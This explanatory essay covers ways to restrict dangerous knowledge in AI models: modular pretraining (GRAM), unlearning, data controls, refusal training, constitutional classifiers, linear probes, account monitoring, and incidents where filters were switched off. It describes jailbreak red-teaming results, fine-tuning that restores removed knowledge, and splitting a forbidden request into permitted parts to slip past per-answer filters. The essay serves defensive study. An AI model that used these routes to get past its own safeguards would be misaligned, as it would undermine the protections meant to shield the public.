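*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to get all 16 versions from one training run. The work comes from the technology company AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic. The method, *gradient-routed auxiliary modules* (GRAM), stores most of what the model learns about each sensitive subject in a separate group of neurons, which the developer can switch off or delete.

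The idea builds on *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024). During ordinary training, an error on any piece of text can change every weight in the network, and the *gradient* specifies how much to change each one. Gradient routing multiplies these changes by numbers that depend on the text, and multiplying by zero leaves a weight unchanged. A developer can therefore choose which part of the network learns from which text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) develops a version called selective gradient masking, in which only a designated removable set of weights changes when the model trains on dangerous material.

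Before training begins, GRAM adds small groups of new neurons, called modules, to every layer of the network. Each layer gets one module for each sensitive subject. In the main experiment, each module was a tenth as wide as the general block of neurons beside it. Suppose one of the subjects is tides. Training then works as follows.

1. When the model trains on general text, the general weights learn as usual. Now and then, the developer also switches on a randomly chosen module, so that the model learns to handle general text whether or not the modules are present.
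2. When the model trains on text about tides, it uses both its general weights and the tide module to predict the next token. It can therefore use what it already knows about grammar and arithmetic.
3. The tide module always learns from its errors on this text. The general weights often stay frozen, so most of the new knowledge goes into the module.
4. After training, the developer keeps the tide module for users who need it and deletes it for everyone else.

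Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* simplifies the third step by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model trains on sensitive text. In the paper's main experiment, those weights were updated on about half of the batches of sensitive text. The developer has to choose this proportion. Updating the general weights on more batches makes the complete model better at the subject but leaves more of the knowledge in place after deletion.

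A module doesn't have to learn basic language, because the general weights already supply it. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with DEMix, an older design that gives each subject a module but has no shared general block. DEMix did poorly when some subjects had much less data than others, since each module had to learn the basics from its own small dataset.

### How GRAM compares with filtering

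Roland and colleagues measured performance with a *compute ratio*. They trained an ordinary model on all the data and recorded its loss throughout. If a restricted model ends with a loss that the ordinary model reached 60 per cent of the way through its training, its ratio is 0.60. A ratio of 1 means the two models ended with the same loss.

The first experiment used two million short children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues compared a 26-million-parameter model, which had removable modules for four of the topics, with separate models trained on filtered data. The second experiment used an 800-million-parameter model trained on 16 billion tokens of web text, code and scientific papers. Its modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a less common programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each subject had only about 40 million tokens.

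| Material | GRAM | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Stories: general topics | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Stories: topics kept | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Stories: one of the topics removed | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Second experiment, with half the labels missing: subjects removed | 0.60 | 0.85 |

When all the labels were present, GRAM and filtering also gave similar results in the second experiment, but filtering needed five training runs to produce five versions. A model that lacks knowledge of a topic can still have a ratio of about 0.6, because much of predicting any text depends on grammar and common words, which even a perfectly filtered model learns elsewhere. Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module mainly affected a small number of specialised tokens, so the average may understate how much of the subject the model lost.

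The result with missing labels is more surprising, because GRAM removed more than filtering did. A filter treats an unlabelled virology paper as general text, so the whole model learns from it. GRAM keeps every module switched on for unlabelled text. Roland and colleagues think that the virology module, which has already specialised, then absorbs most of what the model learns from such a paper. This could be valuable in practice, since real labels are never complete. But the researchers removed labels at random and leave open what happens when labelling errors have a pattern. For example, a classifier might consistently miss lecture transcripts, and the module might absorb those less well.

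They also tested a variant of O'Brien's proposal that takes less compute. They trained a model on general data alone, froze it, and trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each sensitive subject. With complete labels and one subject at a time, this worked about as well as GRAM. Fully retraining a separate copy for each subject gave similar results, which supports O'Brien's original version. The adapters did worse when several were active at once, whereas GRAM handled virology equally well whether one module or all four were on. If a company needs only one or two specialist versions, the simpler methods may be enough.

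Switching modules separately could also help prevent dangerous combinations. If two subjects are harmless alone but dangerous together, a company could offer either module to users who need it and never switch on both. This would rule out 4 of the 16 configurations. It would not stop two users from pooling their answers, or one user from pasting text about the second subject into the prompt. It would also fail if the general weights had learned enough about either subject. Roland and colleagues did not test tasks that require knowledge from two modules.

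### Larger models and harder attacks

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, while keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. At each size, the amount of sensitive text was 1 per cent of the amount of general text. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, apart from a jump in its virology score at 5 billion parameters, which the researchers attribute to their training settings. They trained each of the two largest sizes only once, so chance could account for some of the differences there.

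With both methods, the compute ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew. This is probably because a small model mostly learns general language, which it can get from any text, while a large one learns more that is specific to each subject. Roland and colleagues point out that larger restricted models were still better at the removed subjects, in absolute terms, than smaller ones. A large restricted model could therefore exceed a danger threshold that a small unrestricted model stays below.

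The researchers tested whether the knowledge could return by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens from a removed subject. GRAM resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. MaxEnt, a form of unlearning that trains a finished model to make near-random predictions on a subject, was mostly reversed. But half a million tokens is only 0.003 per cent of the 800-million-parameter model's training data. The fine-tuning attack by O'Brien and colleagues used a share nearly twenty times as large and still cost little.

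Resistance also seemed to increase with model size, but the researchers used the same number of tokens to attack every model, so the attack became weaker relative to the original training as the models grew. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this and expect that a better-funded attacker could partly restore even a filtered model. Their results show that GRAM can match filtering against a weak attack, but they don't show how much a determined attack would cost.

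The models have only been pretrained to predict text, and nobody knows whether training them to follow instructions would keep the subjects separate or mix them again. Roland and colleagues measured loss, not success at real tasks. They warn that GRAM would take considerable engineering work and add complexity that companies may want to avoid. Anthropic has not used it in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will.

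GRAM also doesn't solve entanglement, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. If vaccine research and a dangerous task need the same concept, deleting the module removes that concept from both. If the concept also appears throughout ordinary biology text, the general weights learn it and deletion won't remove it. Approved users can keep the module and so avoid losing the concept, but GRAM can't make a shared concept safe for everyone else.

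GRAM's benefits also depend on how the model is released. A company that releases open weights could delete the modules first, so that nobody could switch them back on. AE Studio's newsletter, *GRAM momentum edition*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pointed to GRAM as a promising way to make open-weight models safer. A hosted service still keeps the complete model for approved users, so someone who stole its weights would get every module, and someone who took over an approved account could use whatever that account allowed. A LessWrong discussion, *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, raises the possibility that a model that keeps learning after release might work out the missing knowledge again. Deleting a module would not prevent this, and filtering has the same problem.

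### Forgetting everything except one subject

A hospital or a school may not need a general-purpose model. *Exclusive Unlearning*, published in April 2026, describes a way to impose a keep list on a finished model. The developer supplies examples of the one subject to preserve, such as medicine, and needs no list of dangerous material.

The method has the model generate a wide range of text, on the assumption that this text reflects what it knows. Further training then pushes its predictions on that text towards a uniform distribution, in which every possible next token is equally likely. At the same time, the model trains normally on the medical examples. The quantity that training minimises is

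λ × (forgetting loss) + (1 − λ) × (loss on the subject to keep)

where λ sets the balance between the two. The forgetting loss is lowest when the predictions are uniform. In use, a separate check recognises near-uniform predictions and replaces the resulting nonsense with a fixed refusal.

The researchers tested this on four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. After they kept medical knowledge and removed the rest, harmful requests succeeded at most 1 per cent of the time, even with disguises that the training had not included. Ordinary unlearning, which used 40,000 harmful examples, also blocked plain requests, but disguised ones still succeeded 21 to 42 per cent of the time. The researchers found that disguises made harmful requests look more like general text inside the model. This helped the requests get past unlearning that targeted only harmful text, but not past the method that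 also removed general text.

The cost was very high. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest model, OLMo-2-7B.

| Test | Before | After keeping only medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions, average of four sets | 50.6 | 47.5 |
| School science, easier questions | 76.3 | 47.9 |
| MMLU exam questions | 44.2 | 23.1 |
| School mathematics problems | 71.3 | 0.4 |

Guessing scores about 25 per cent on MMLU, so the model lost essentially all of its measurable advantage over guessing there. Losing mathematics could matter even in medicine, since calculating a dose takes arithmetic. The model kept some science, probably because it represents questions about health and biology much like medical ones.

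That overlap also limits what the low success rate shows. The harmful requests in the tests were easy to separate because most were far from medicine in the model's internal representation. A dangerous task that relies on medical knowledge would be much harder to exclude, because the keep list would protect the knowledge that task needs. *Exclusive Unlearning* is therefore most promising for a narrow service whose subject has little to do with the danger. Even there, further training can restore the forgotten abilities, as the earlier fine-tuning result showed.

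### Restricting the data itself

All these methods let a developer collect sensitive data and then limit what a model learns from it. A proposal published in *Science* in February 2026 would act earlier, using "Biosecurity Data Levels" to restrict access to biological data according to the capability it could give an AI model. Data that added little to a dangerous capability could stay open, while data that added a lot would have stricter controls.

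This could matter most for filtered open-weight models. Restoring the protein models took few resources, partly because Maiwald and colleagues already had the data that the filter had removed. An attacker who had to find or produce that data first could need far more.

One objection is that controls can't recall data people have already copied. They would be most effective for new measurements and least effective for the large public collections that developers use today. It is also hard to know in advance which data gives a model a capability. In the largest protein model, one virus family accounted for most of the damage to language modelling, so a rule that treated all virus data alike would restrict a lot of material for little benefit. A more precise rule would require training models with and without each kind of data, and repeating those experiments as models improved.

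Researchers who develop vaccines or track outbreaks may need the same data that would be most useful for causing harm. An approval process could give them access, but it would slow their work, and small laboratories might struggle to meet the security requirements. A company that filters its own model leaves the original data available to these researchers. Restrictions at the source affect everyone who uses the data, including people who never train an AI model, so they need a stronger justification than a filter does.

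## Filtering requests and answers

A developer who leaves dangerous knowledge in a model can train the model to refuse certain requests and run separate programs that check each request and answer. Unlike a gap in the training data, these safeguards have to work every time someone uses the model.

### Training a model to refuse

Refusal training starts with requests, some that the model should answer and some that it should decline. In fine-tuning, the developer pairs each request with a good response and trains the model to produce it. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and an automatic score rewards it for declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The harmless requests are needed because a model rewarded only for refusing would learn to refuse everything.

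The scoring happens only during training. No separate program calculates how dangerous a user's request is when it arrives. Training has made the model likely to refuse some prompts, and it writes a refusal one token at a time, like any other answer. The developer therefore can't make the model stricter by changing a setting, and the model may not refuse a dangerous prompt that is unlike those in the training data.

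A *jailbreak* is a way of prompting a model that gets it to answer despite its safeguards. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested a model at Anthropic on jailbreak attempts aimed at chemical-weapons information. The model refused only 14 per cent of them by itself, but over 95 per cent when separate classifiers checked the requests and its answers. Refusal training was therefore weak against the people it is most important to stop. The 14 per cent doesn't measure how often the model would refuse a plain harmful request, because people design jailbreaks to defeat refusal training.

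### What a classifier scores and when it stops an answer

Anthropic's classifiers are language models fine-tuned to recognise harmful content. The developers write a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining school chemistry but not acquiring restricted chemicals. Another language model then writes many requests and answers of each kind, which the developers translate and rephrase to add variety. The classifiers learn from these examples. To cover a new danger, the developers change the list, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers, without changing the main model.

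The 2025 system handles a request in three steps.

1. An input classifier reads the whole prompt and estimates the probability that it is harmful. If the estimate is above a chosen threshold, the system refuses.
2. Otherwise, the model begins its answer. After every token, an output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful.
3. If that estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer at once.

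Suppose a harbour office forbids its chatbot to advise skippers on when to leave, and sets the filter's threshold at 0.5. An answer opens with general remarks about tides, which score 0.03. It then turns to the depth of the harbour entrance, and the score rises to 0.2. When it begins a sentence about the best time to leave, the score reaches 0.7 and the filter stops the answer.

When an output classifier stops an answer partway, the user keeps the text already on the screen, so the classifier's score has to rise before the forbidden detail appears. Sharma and colleagues therefore train the classifier to predict from each partial answer whether the whole answer is harmful. In one version of the training, the classifier's prediction at any point is its highest score so far. This matches actual use, where a single high score stops the answer regardless of what would have come next.

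### Thresholds and false alarms

Lowering a classifier's threshold for flagging requests catches more harmful ones but also blocks more harmless ones. Because harmful requests are rare, even a classifier that seldom flags harmless requests can produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that detects 95 per cent of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless ones would flag 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 flagged requests would be harmful.

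The table adds two other invented thresholds for the same classifier.

| Threshold | Harmful requests blocked | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful share of blocked requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 20 | 1,000 | 7.4% |
| Middle | 95 | 5 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
| Low | 99 | 1 | 100,000 | 0.1% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the low one blocks four more harmful requests and 90,000 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile only if missing one harmful request is worse than blocking 22,500 harmless ones. This is probably not true of a question about a common drug, but it may well be true of a request for serious help with a weapon that could start a pandemic.

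Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in 2026 with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company expected many false alarms and accepted them because misuse could be catastrophic. The alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months. A flagged request goes to Opus 5, a model with less biological ability, so after a false alarm the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

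In August 2026, Anthropic replaced the classifier, and in its own tests the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model fell by about 85 per cent. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. A better classifier can reduce both false alarms and missed harm, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. Anthropic says the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but the announcement doesn't include the rate of missed harm, so outsiders can't tell how much of the drop came from greater accuracy and how much from greater leniency.

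Classifiers also have trouble separating dangerous knowledge from useful knowledge. For example, scientists isolated toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Fable 5 still redirects requests about toxicology, virology and molecular design, and Anthropic acknowledges that professional biologists can't yet use it for research. But a company can exempt approved users from a classifier without training another model.

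### Anthropic's measurements

Before settling on a practical system, Sharma and colleagues tested a stricter prototype. They invited 405 people to find a *universal* jailbreak, one that works on nearly all questions in a subject, and offered up to 15,000 dollars. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90 per cent confidence interval about 3,200 to 7,400) trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions. None got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model would give, though some did obtain harmful information.

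The prototype refused too many harmless requests for ordinary use. The later version, which blocked over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts in automated tests, raised refusals on real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 per cent to the computation needed to run the model. The 4,720 hours of testing were done on the prototype, so their results cannot be combined with the later version's 0.38-point increase to describe a single system.

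*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that takes much less compute to run. Jerry Wei helped lead the work. He prefers classifiers to data filtering, partly because a company can update them. The researchers made three changes.

A single *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the request, replaced the pair of classifiers. An answer such as "yes, at six" may be harmless or harmful depending on the request, and a classifier that reads only the answer can't distinguish the two cases.

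They also arranged classifiers in two stages. The first stage uses little computation, checks everything, and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage. Because the first stage doesn't refuse anything, its false alarms use some computation but don't block users.

Finally, they used a *linear probe* as the first stage. A probe reads the internal activity that the main model already produces as it writes. It multiplies each number in that activity by a learned weight and adds up the results:

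score = *w*<sub>1</sub>*a*<sub>1</sub> + *w*<sub>2</sub>*a*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*

Here the *a* values are the model's activity at one token, the *w* values are the learned weights, and *b* is a constant. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers calculate that this takes about 377,000 operations per token. Running a small separate model with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 20,000 times as many.

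Training the probe was harder because a harmful answer and a harmless one can begin with the same harmless words. Ordinary training would push the probe towards giving those shared words a 50 per cent probability of harm. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave more weight to errors where the probe's predicted probability of harm was highest, so it could score a harmless opening as harmless. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd word would not cause the probe to flag a whole answer.

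In the final system, the probe passes about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a separate classifier. The system then decides using a weighted average of the two scores, with 55 per cent of the weight on the probe. The combination worked better than either part alone, probably because the two make different mistakes. On its own, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

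The table compares four systems. A jailbreak is serious if it got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer.

| System | Computing cost (first row = 100) | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
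| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The fall in added computation is large and convincing. If the system in the first row added roughly the 23.7 per cent that Sharma and colleagues reported, the system in the last row would add less than 1 per cent. The refusal rate is also low. At 0.05 per cent, a service would refuse 5,000 of every 10 million requests, some of which may be harmful. Cunningham and colleagues compare this rate with the earlier 0.38 per cent, but their own version of the older design refused only 0.073 per cent, so most of the improvement probably came from something other than the new design.

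There is weaker evidence that the last system is harder to break, because testers found only one jailbreak against it. At the first system's rate, they would have found between three and four on average in 198,000 attempts, with about a 12 per cent chance of finding one or none. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and rewards partway through the series.

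Paid volunteers also don't represent the most capable attackers. No participant in the reward programme found a universal jailbreak for the two-stage system in the third row, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 risk report, notes that the UK AI Security Institute seems much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. This comparison is second-hand and gives no success rate, but it suggests that figures from a company's own tests overstate the strength of its classifiers.

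### When permitted answers add up to harm

A classifier judges a request, an answer or a conversation, but the harm in a dangerous combination may not lie in any one of them. Suppose the harbour office's chatbot may not advise skippers on whether they can leave at six. Over several days, a skipper asks it for the charted depth, the height of the tide, the depth of the keel and the meaning of the depths on a chart. Each answer is ordinary, but the skipper combines them to work out whether the boat can leave at six. To prevent this by judging single answers, the office would have to block one of the four for everybody. Other users need that answer for harmless purposes, so the office would face the same problem as a developer who removes a building block.

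*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) formally describes what such filters can't do. It defines a filter as a function *f* with a set *P* of permitted texts. If a text *x* is in *P*, then *f*(*x*) = *x*, and the user sees it unchanged. If not, the filter replaces it with a permitted text, such as a refusal. The argument concerns *semantic* filters, which decide whether a text is in *P* by its meaning and not by a list of banned words.

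Glukhov and colleagues begin with programs, whose meaning is what they do when they run. Rice's theorem implies that no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether its behaviour is permitted, unless all behaviours are permitted or none are. Any filter for programs will therefore misjudge some of them or fail to reach a decision. The theorem assumes computers with unlimited memory, so, as they acknowledge, it doesn't strictly apply to real ones. It also doesn't establish how many programs a filter would get wrong, and a filter that is right about nearly all the programs people request would still be useful.

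Their main theorem covers texts of limited length. It assumes that a forbidden text stays forbidden after any rewriting the reader can reverse, since the content survives. It also assumes that the model can carry out any rewriting the user asks for, and that the filter checks only the answer. The proof is by contradiction.

1. Suppose that some texts are permitted and others are forbidden.
2. Then some reversible rule turns a forbidden text into a permitted one.
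3. When the filter sees that permitted text, it can't tell whether the text is what it seems or a forbidden text rewritten by the rule.
4. The reader may know how to reverse the rule, so the filter has to forbid the text.
5. But the text was permitted, which is a contradiction. So the filter must permit everything or nothing.

The proof is valid, but its fourth step requires a filter to block any text that some reader *might* be able to turn into something harmful, however unlikely that is. A practical classifier estimates probabilities, and an answer about tides is almost always just about tides. Glukhov and colleagues also concede that the theorem doesn't cover filters that check the request as well as the answer, and that they did not consider filters that use a model's internal activity. The exchange classifier and the probe fall under these exceptions. The theorem therefore rules out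 a perfect filter on answers alone, but gives little indication of how often a good classifier fails.

Their argument about combinations is more troublesome in practice because it applies to filters of every kind. A forbidden text *w* can consist of permitted parts *e*<sub>1</sub> to *e<sub>n</sub>* arranged in a structure *S*:

*w* = *S*(*e*<sub>1</sub>, …, *e<sub>n</sub>*)

If a user obtains the parts in separate conversations, a filter that sees one conversation at a time cannot recognise *w*, even if it judges each part correctly. The closure condition applies here too, with the user supplying the rule that joins the parts.

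The user has to know that rule or get it from the model. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model reveals nothing by printing single letters, because anyone able to arrange them into a forbidden text must already know the text. The danger is greatest when working out the parts is most of the difficulty and the way to join them is common knowledge, as with the skipper's sum. A tool can also join the parts if it carries out a series of instructions that are each harmless.

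A company could avoid the problem by approving every request and answer in advance and checking what the answers reveal in combination. But 1,000 approved answers form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three, and a model limited to 1,000 answers would be little more than a reference table. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that harmless answers can also raise another model's harmful capability.

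### Monitoring accounts over time

Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security, where perfect detection is seldom possible and people rely on access controls and user monitoring. A host that keeps records can review everything an account has asked for, which lets it see the parts of a combination together and combine many weak signals into a stronger one.

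Suppose a classifier flags 30 per cent of the requests that belong to a harmful project and 1 per cent of ordinary requests. It would be too inaccurate for blocking, since it misses most harmful requests and wrongly flags 100,000 of every 10 million ordinary ones. Now suppose each account makes 20 requests, and the host investigates any account with at least four flags. If the flags are independent, the host will investigate 89 per cent of the harmful projects but only about 1 in 23,000 ordinary accounts. In practice the flags are not independent, because a vaccine researcher, for example, may trigger one with every other request. The accounts that the host investigates will therefore include many legitimate specialists.

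Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) presents cases of misuse from December 2025 to August 2026, five of them in biology. Leong (2026) reports in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* that Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, stressed that users rarely ask outright for help with a biological weapon. The threat comes from a series of small, highly specialised pieces of help. Anthropic banned some accounts and limited other suspicious ones to older, less capable models.

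Over 30 days, Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that might be a concern, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The people in the five biology cases were working scientists, and Anthropic could not be certain whether any of them intended harm. Monitoring can therefore find projects that unfold over many requests, but nobody knows what share it finds because the number that went unnoticed is unknown.

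Monitoring also has drawbacks that a better classifier won't remove. The host has to keep and search its users' conversations, which some users will object to. It sees only its own service, so it can't connect an answer it gave with one from a competitor or a textbook. It may also recognise a pattern only after the user has received most of the help, and although banning the account then prevents further help, the user still has the earlier answers.

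### When nobody notices that the filter is off

A classifier protects a model only while the classifier is running and connected to the right traffic. During the 2025 tests, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues discovered that the classifier had flagged the answers, but a fault in the surrounding software let through up to 128 more tokens after each flag.

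Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August 2026, revealed a far larger failure. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted these people, but many of those firms could not have screened out even a less sophisticated attacker.

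A single software setting meant for internal use caused the lapse. It turned off both the blocking and the logging of alarms, so no alarm reached a reviewer, which explains how the lapse could last 11 months. Had the alarms still been logged, a growing list of flagged but unblocked exchanges might have alerted someone.

Anthropic still had the transcripts and later searched them with another model, Claude Sonnet 5, which flagged 1,197 exchanges. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* reports that the company's own teams had produced 757 of these, and that all but 62 of the rest were deliberate safety tests. Staff read those 62 and a sample of 30 from the tests. They found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations with potential for both good and harm. People read fewer than 100 of the 133 million exchanges, so how reassuring the result is depends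 on how rarely Sonnet 5 misses harmful content.

Anthropic concluded from the lapse that other, still unknown gaps of the same kind are now more likely to exist. Clubic also reports that contractors at a data-labelling firm exploited a flaw to obtain a key to the non-public model Mythos Preview, and that the access lasted several weeks. Neither incident required anyone to fool a classifier. Block rates from tests don't count failures like these, because testers attack a system that is switched on. Anthropic has since begun to build controls against a similar mistake, in which employees accidentally run the company's own agents with weaker safeguards, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

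Filtering can fail on an open-weight model without anyone making a mistake, because users can run the model without the classifier and there are no accounts to monitor. Refusal training is built into the weights, but users can undo it by fine-tuning.

### Does filtering at use make advance restriction redundant?

Critics of data filtering argue that a company has to filter requests and answers anyway. An agent can look up what its training data left out, so the company still has to screen what the agent finds and writes. If that screening can stop an agent that has looked up dangerous knowledge, it can also stop a model that learned it in training. Removing the knowledge from the training data would then add no protection and make the model less useful.

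The argument assumes that the model has a host, which an open-weight model doesn't, so filtering at use can't make advance restriction redundant there. Open-weight models are the clearest case for advance restriction, even though recovering the knowledge has taken few resources in tests so far. Anyone who removes the refusals from a model trained on unfiltered data can get its knowledge. If the training data was filtered, they also need the missing data and some skill in training.

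Someone who steals a hosted model's weights has the same access to it as to an open model. According to thezvi, Anthropic does not claim that its security could keep nation-states from stealing its weights. But a state able to steal a leading model could presumably also afford to teach it the missing subject. Restricting the model's knowledge in advance would matter more if the stolen weights later spread to people with less money and expertise. Possible theft is therefore a good reason to restrict a model in advance, but a weaker one than open release.

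For a hosted model, the argument depends on whether the classifier is good enough. No classifier stops every harmful request, so a second safeguard is useful if it fails in different cases. In the example with 100 harmful requests, the classifier misses five. If the model lacks the knowledge to answer 60 per cent of harmful requests, and the two safeguards fail independently, only two of those five get a useful answer. The restriction matters more if someone accidentally turns the classifier off, because the model then gives useful answers to 40 of the 100 requests instead of all of them.

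It is plausible that data filtering and the classifier fail independently in accidents, since a wrong setting on a contractor platform has no effect on what a model learned in pretraining. This is less plausible with a determined attacker, because someone skilled enough to get past the classifier may also be able to find the missing passage and put it in the prompt. For example, circuit breaking combined with data filtering failed against fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the answer. An agent with unrestricted search would find the missing passage even if the attacker lacked the skill to do so.

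When both safeguards work, restricting what a model knows also helps filtering, because a model that lacks the knowledge has to look it up, which gives the host more to inspect. This is a reason to doubt that screening works equally well whether a model remembers something or looks it up.

Restricting what a model knows can also fail through carelessness. Anthropic meant to keep a set of transcripts from an alignment experiment out of its training data. Thezvi reports that the filters were misconfigured and removed none of the transcripts for several generations of models before anyone noticed. The transcripts had nothing to do with weapons, but a filter for a dangerous subject could fail in the same way, and this would be harder to fix than a classifier left switched off.
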